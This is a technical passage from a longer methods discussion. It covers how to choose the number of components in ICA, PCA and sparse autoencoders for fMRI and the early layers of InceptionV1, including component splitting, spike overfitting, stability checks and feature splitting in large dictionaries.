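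With few components, ICA merges brain networks. According to *Dimensionality of ICA in resting-state fMRI*, two components typically give one map that combines the visual areas with those for movement and touch, and another that resembles the default mode network, a group of areas that are active at rest. With three components, the visual areas usually separate from the movement and touch areas. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* cites work by Abou-Elseoud and colleagues, who found a single default mode network with 10 components. With more components, they often found it split into two or more parts, and with 50 it split into as many as four.

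Merging and splitting can also happen at the same n. In *Robustness, spatial detail, and pitfalls of fixed ICA dimensionality*, Ambrosi, Lancione and colleagues (2026) scanned volunteers at magnetic field strengths of 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla and compared the resulting components with ten brain networks from an earlier study. With n fixed at 20, three visual networks tended to merge at the two lower strengths and separated only at 7 tesla, where the default mode, sensorimotor and auditory networks were each spread over several components. Each group had only nine to eleven people, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the result suggests that there may be no single n that suits every part of the data.

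A similar mixture seems likely in conv2d0. With few components, ICA may combine frequency with contrast because it has too few directions to separate them. With more, it may split a green/purple component into separate ones for vertical and horizontal borders. A viewer would mark green/purple as found in both cases. With 64 components, each will probably lie close to a single filter. So the directions most like tuning dimensions should appear at some intermediate number of components, if ICA finds any.

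This suggests looking at several values of n together. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* recommends the same for brain imaging. It rates decompositions with 20 and 70 components as more informative than the others, but reports that the maps were interpretable at every n. If people can interpret the components at any n, interpretability is a poor guide to which n is right.

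### Components that copy a single sample

If n is too large for the amount of data, ICA can return components that mostly reflect a few samples. In their 2001 textbook, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja illustrate this with three sparse signals of 500 samples each, mixed into 500 recordings with a little noise. When they kept three principal components, ICA recovered the signals. With 50, it still found them, but with more noise. With 400, it returned spikes, signals that are almost zero except at one sample.

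Spikes appear because they are extremely non-Gaussian. Suppose ICA points a direction straight at one whitened sample. An average sample has a squared length of n, so its coordinate along that direction is √n, and its fourth power is n². Averaged over T samples, this one sample adds

n² / T

to the kurtosis. In the textbook's example, this is 0.02 for three components, 5 for 50 and 320 for 400. A Laplace source has a kurtosis of 3, so it easily beats a spike in the first case and has no chance in the last.

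Dey and colleagues used a million activation vectors, so n²/T is 0.0003 with 16 components and 0.004 with 64. An average vector therefore can't produce a spike, but an extreme one might. With 16 components, a vector whose squared length is 100 times the average would add 2.6 to the kurtosis, though it would affect log cosh, FastICA's usual measure, much less. Overfitting is thus a smaller problem here than in fMRI, where data are scarcer, and splitting is probably a bigger problem than overfitting.

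In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) distinguish two kinds of overfitting. ICA returns spikes when there are too few samples or a lot of noise, and smooth bumps when the data are dominated by slow changes and have a 1/f power spectrum. They argue that the basic ICA model can't solve the problem of bumps. The textbook gives an intuitive reason for the bumps. If a signal stays constant for k samples at a time, T samples contain only T/k distinct values, which effectively reduces the amount of data.

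The same could happen with activation vectors from neighbouring positions. Adjacent positions of a conv2d0 filter share five of their seven pixel columns, so taking every position from 80 photographs would give a million vectors but far fewer independent ones. Dey and colleagues avoided this by keeping one vector per photograph.

Overfitted components are especially hard to recognise in image data because they can look like good results. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado, in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, applied FastICA with kurtosis to 12 by 12 pixel patches, keeping all 144 dimensions. They used 1,764 patches from one photograph and then 24,000 from a collection of natural scenes. Most components had one very large spike. In the patch that causes a spike, one coordinate is much larger than the others, so the component's direction is roughly a copy of that patch. These patches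 contained edges, so the directions looked like edge patterns.

For these two sets of patches, n²/T is about 12 and 0.9 respectively, and edge patches would exceed the average because they have high contrast. Other researchers obtained the edge patterns that ICA finds in photographs using different measures of non-Gaussianity, so these patterns can't all be copies. But a component that looks like an edge isn't by itself evidence of a general pattern. For conv2d0, a researcher could remove the hundred longest whitened vectors, run ICA again and check whether it finds the same directions.

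Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado also show why keeping more dimensions changes what ICA finds. Whitening gives a component with a hundredth of the leading component's variance ten times the measuring weight. In photographs, the low-variance components contain the finest detail, and the measuring weights that ICA found were all high-pass, meaning they respond to fine detail and ignore gradual changes.

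### Repeating the decomposition

One way to check components is to run ICA many times and see which ones reappear. ICASSO, a procedure by Himberg and Hyvärinen, does this and groups similar components from different runs into clusters. A tight cluster means that a component is repeatable. *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression* describes a typical use with 30 components and ten runs, each using resampled data and a new random starting point.

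ICASSO gives each cluster an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every run gave an identical component. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, which applies ICA to another kind of brain scan, cites a threshold of 0.8 from earlier work. Its 20 runs differed only in their starting points. Such runs test whether the algorithm reaches the same solution each time. Testing whether a new sample would give the same solution requires resampling.

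Researchers can also choose n by checking how closely repeated runs agree. In *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data*, n ranged from 25 to 110 in steps of 5, with 300 runs for each value. To compare two runs, the procedure multiplies the mixing matrix of one by the unmixing matrix of the other. If the runs find the same components, apart from order, sign and scale, the product has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, and the disagreement score is zero. The study used 100 components, although two statistical estimates had given averages of about 72 and 77.

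In the example of four neurons tuned to orientation, ICA would find the same plane in every run but return different axes, so its components would score badly on stability. If several components are unstable but their joint subspace is stable, they may describe a circular attribute, and discarding them would be a mistake. A stable component can still be a blend of sources. In the two-source example, ICA returns the same blend in every run when n is 1.

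### Rules for choosing the number

There are several rules for choosing the number of components, n, from the data. The most common is to keep enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Hyvärinen and Oja mention 90% as an example, and say that researchers often choose n by trial and error.

Parallel analysis compares the data with a version that has no correlations. A researcher shuffles each neuron's responses separately across the samples, runs PCA on the shuffled data, and keeps the original components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled ones. Information criteria, such as the Akaike and Bayesian criteria (AIC and BIC), score how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Stability rules select the most repeatable components, or the value of n that gives the most repeatable ones.

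These rules disagree even on the two-source example:

| Rule | What it favours | Components kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the variance | Low reconstruction error | 1 |
| 90% of the variance | Low reconstruction error | 2 |
| Parallel analysis | More shared variance than unrelated neurons would have | 1 |
| AIC or BIC | A good fit for few parameters | 1 |
| Stability of principal components | The same components in new samples | 2 |
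| Stability of ICA components | The same components in new runs and samples | 1 or 2 |

The first principal component explains 85% of the variance, so the explained-variance rule keeps one component at an 80% threshold and two at 90%. Parallel analysis keeps only the first, because the component variances are 1.71 and 0.29 in the real data and 1.5 and 0.5 after shuffling. AIC and BIC also keep one, because one component plus a noise term can reproduce any covariance matrix of two neurons. Three of the six rules (parallel analysis, AIC and BIC) would therefore make ICA return the blend, as would the explained-variance rule with an 80% threshold.

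Criteria for choosing the number of components disagree much more on real data. For one fMRI dataset in *Snowball ICA*, four criteria gave 16, 648, 806 and 830 components. The 16 components kept 22% of the variance, and the 830 kept 71%.

Majeed and Avison (2014), in *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis*, explain that AIC, BIC and related criteria can misestimate the number of sources partly because they assume Gaussian sources, noise that is equally strong in every direction, and independent observations. ICA needs non-Gaussian sources, and neighbouring voxels aren't independent. In simulated data with 15 known sources, the stability of principal components under resampling gave more accurate estimates of the number of sources than the information criteria did, over a wide range of noise levels.

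The simulation also shows that a variance threshold can miss real sources. Its 15 sources have variances of 1², 2², 3² and so on up to 15². If the sources don't overlap and there is no noise, the nine strongest account for 93% of the total variance, so a 90% threshold would drop the other six.

Choosing the number of components by explained variance can also discard colour. In the simulated cone responses of Belsten and colleagues, lightness explains more than 90% of the variance, so keeping only enough components to reach 90% would discard both colour axes. The imbalance should be smaller in conv2d0 if the layer partly whitens its input.

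The information criteria have a different problem in a trained network, whose activations contain no measurement noise. The same photograph always gives the same vector, so there is no noise to separate from the signal, as there is in an fMRI recording. With a million vectors, the penalty for extra components is also tiny compared with the fit term. BIC would separate the 63rd component of a 64-channel layer from the 64th if their variances differed by more than about 1%. It would therefore keep nearly every component, which describes the covariance matrix correctly but doesn't help find tuning dimensions.

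Stability of principal components was the best rule in the simulation, but it could fail in the opposite way. Orientation loops and partial whitening both make the leading variances nearly equal, so a rule that judges components one at a time might discard the most important directions.

For NMF, the reconstruction error of the best solution never increases as n rises, so researchers may look for the point where it stops falling quickly. In the four-neuron example, the error reaches zero at four parts, but this doesn't show whether any part is an orientation axis.

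None of these rules measures whether a component varies with a stimulus attribute. The synthetic grating test described earlier would, and a researcher could repeat it at each n. The required n could differ between PCA and ICA, and between frequency and colour.

### More directions than channels

PCA and ICA can return at most 64 components for a layer with 64 channels. A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than that, because it doesn't calculate coordinates by inverting a matrix. It rebuilds each activation vector as

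x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's are strengths that can't be negative. With more directions than channels, many sets of strengths rebuild the same vector. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which favours solutions with few active directions.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The set of directions, called a dictionary, had twice as many directions as channels in conv2d0 (128 directions) and four times as many in conv2d1 (256). It had eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b, the deepest of the five layers. Training used about 5 billion activation vectors in total, with many repeats.

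The conv2d1 autoencoder split the uncategorised neuron 44 into several features. One of them, a brightness-gradient direction, has its largest weight on that neuron. Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation for each direction. This is a better check than looking only at the images that activate a direction most strongly, because a direction can look consistent at its maximum but respond to something else at lower levels.

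The results for mixed3b are clearest, because Gorton tested them with synthetic curves. The neurons that detect curves leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Some of the autoencoder's learned directions closely matched known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps. The autoencoder thus covered curve orientation more completely than the neurons did, but with additional detectors rather than a single direction along which a curve rotates.

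The autoencoder's sparsity penalty, like the size of its dictionary, affects which patterns get their own direction. One mixed3b neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The maximum strength of the double-curve direction fell, and that of the two single-curve directions rose. A comparison of dictionary sizes therefore has to control for the penalty.

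Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. Bozoukov used k = 32 and dictionaries 16 times as large as the number of channels. This method sets the number of directions separately from the number that can describe a single vector, whereas PCA and ICA use one number for both.

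Bozoukov's study covers mixed4a to mixed4e, where he found directions for animal poses, body parts and dog breeds, so it provides no evidence about edges or colour contrasts in the first layers. It also doesn't compare dictionary sizes or values of k, the limit on active directions. Its settings wouldn't carry over to conv2d0, where a limit of 32 would allow half as many active directions as there are channels, which is hardly sparse. A dictionary can also contain many directions that are never active. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million directions, of which only 12 million were ever active.

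In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained even larger dictionaries, with 24,576 directions, on vision transformers, a newer type of network. To test a direction, they change its strength, rebuild the activation vector and add back the original reconstruction error before passing the result on. The same method would help researchers compare values of n in PCA or ICA, since a decomposition with 4 components wouldn't look worse than one with 16 merely because it discards more of the vector.

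### Why a large dictionary tiles an attribute

The orientation circle shows why extra directions become detectors. Scale the circle to radius 1, and let b be its centre. Place m directions evenly around it, with strengths that can't be negative. From three directions upwards, an autoencoder can rebuild every point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average sum of the strengths is then

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

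which falls towards 1 as m increases. The table also gives the average squared error for a k-sparse autoencoder with k = 1, as a share of the circle's variance:

| Directions | Average sum of strengths | Orientations that activate each direction | Error with only one active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 90° range | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 45° range | 5% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 22.5° range | 1.3% |
| 32 | 1.003 | 11.25° range | 0.3% |

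(The third column is for two active directions. With only one active, each range is half as wide.)

PCA describes the same circle with two signed coordinates, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Their absolute values add up to 1.27 on average, the same as for four directions. Both kinds of autoencoder therefore do better with 8 or 16 detectors than with PCA's two axes. The penalty falls if each orientation has a detector close to it, and the objective does not reward a direction along which orientation changes steadily.

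As the dictionary grows from 4 to 8 directions, a detector for a 90° range splits into detectors for 45° ranges. Researchers call this feature splitting. ICA components split in a similar way, but ICA can find at most 64 directions, while an autoencoder can learn more. The benefit of adding directions shrinks quickly, though. Going from 16 to 32 lowers the sum of strengths by only 1%, so training may get a better result by using the extra directions for patterns that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. An attribute that varies a lot in photographs will probably get more detectors than a rare one.

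Spatial frequency and colour should behave similarly. A dictionary might have separate directions for coarse, medium and fine stripes, where PCA has one component that orders them. For a colour contrast, non-negative strengths already require a separate direction for each end. Further directions can cover the hues in between, such as purple in the eight-direction model of Belsten and colleagues.

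Training runs can also differ because turning all m directions together around the circle leaves the sum of strengths unchanged, so nothing determines where the detectors fall. With eight directions, a detector from one run can be up to 11.25° of orientation from the nearest detector in another. Their cosine similarity is still 0.92 at that distance because the circle lies in a plane. With four directions, the nearest detectors can be farther apart, and their similarity can drop to 0.71. With narrower tuning, the circle becomes a loop that bends through more dimensions, and detectors the same distance apart are less alike. The uneven mix of orientations in photographs would reduce the freedom to turn the directions but might not remove it.

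Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start, so we don't know how stable their directions are. The closest evidence is Peng and colleagues' earlier finding that many directions had no close match after training on different texts. But they changed the training data instead of changing only the random start, and they studied text embeddings rather than a first convolutional layer.

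Even if two runs on conv2d0 placed their orientation detectors differently, the eight detectors in each run could still span the same plane, and PCA on their combined contributions would then recover the same circle. Matching directions one by one would make these runs look different, so the subspaces spanned by groups of related detectors should be compared as well.
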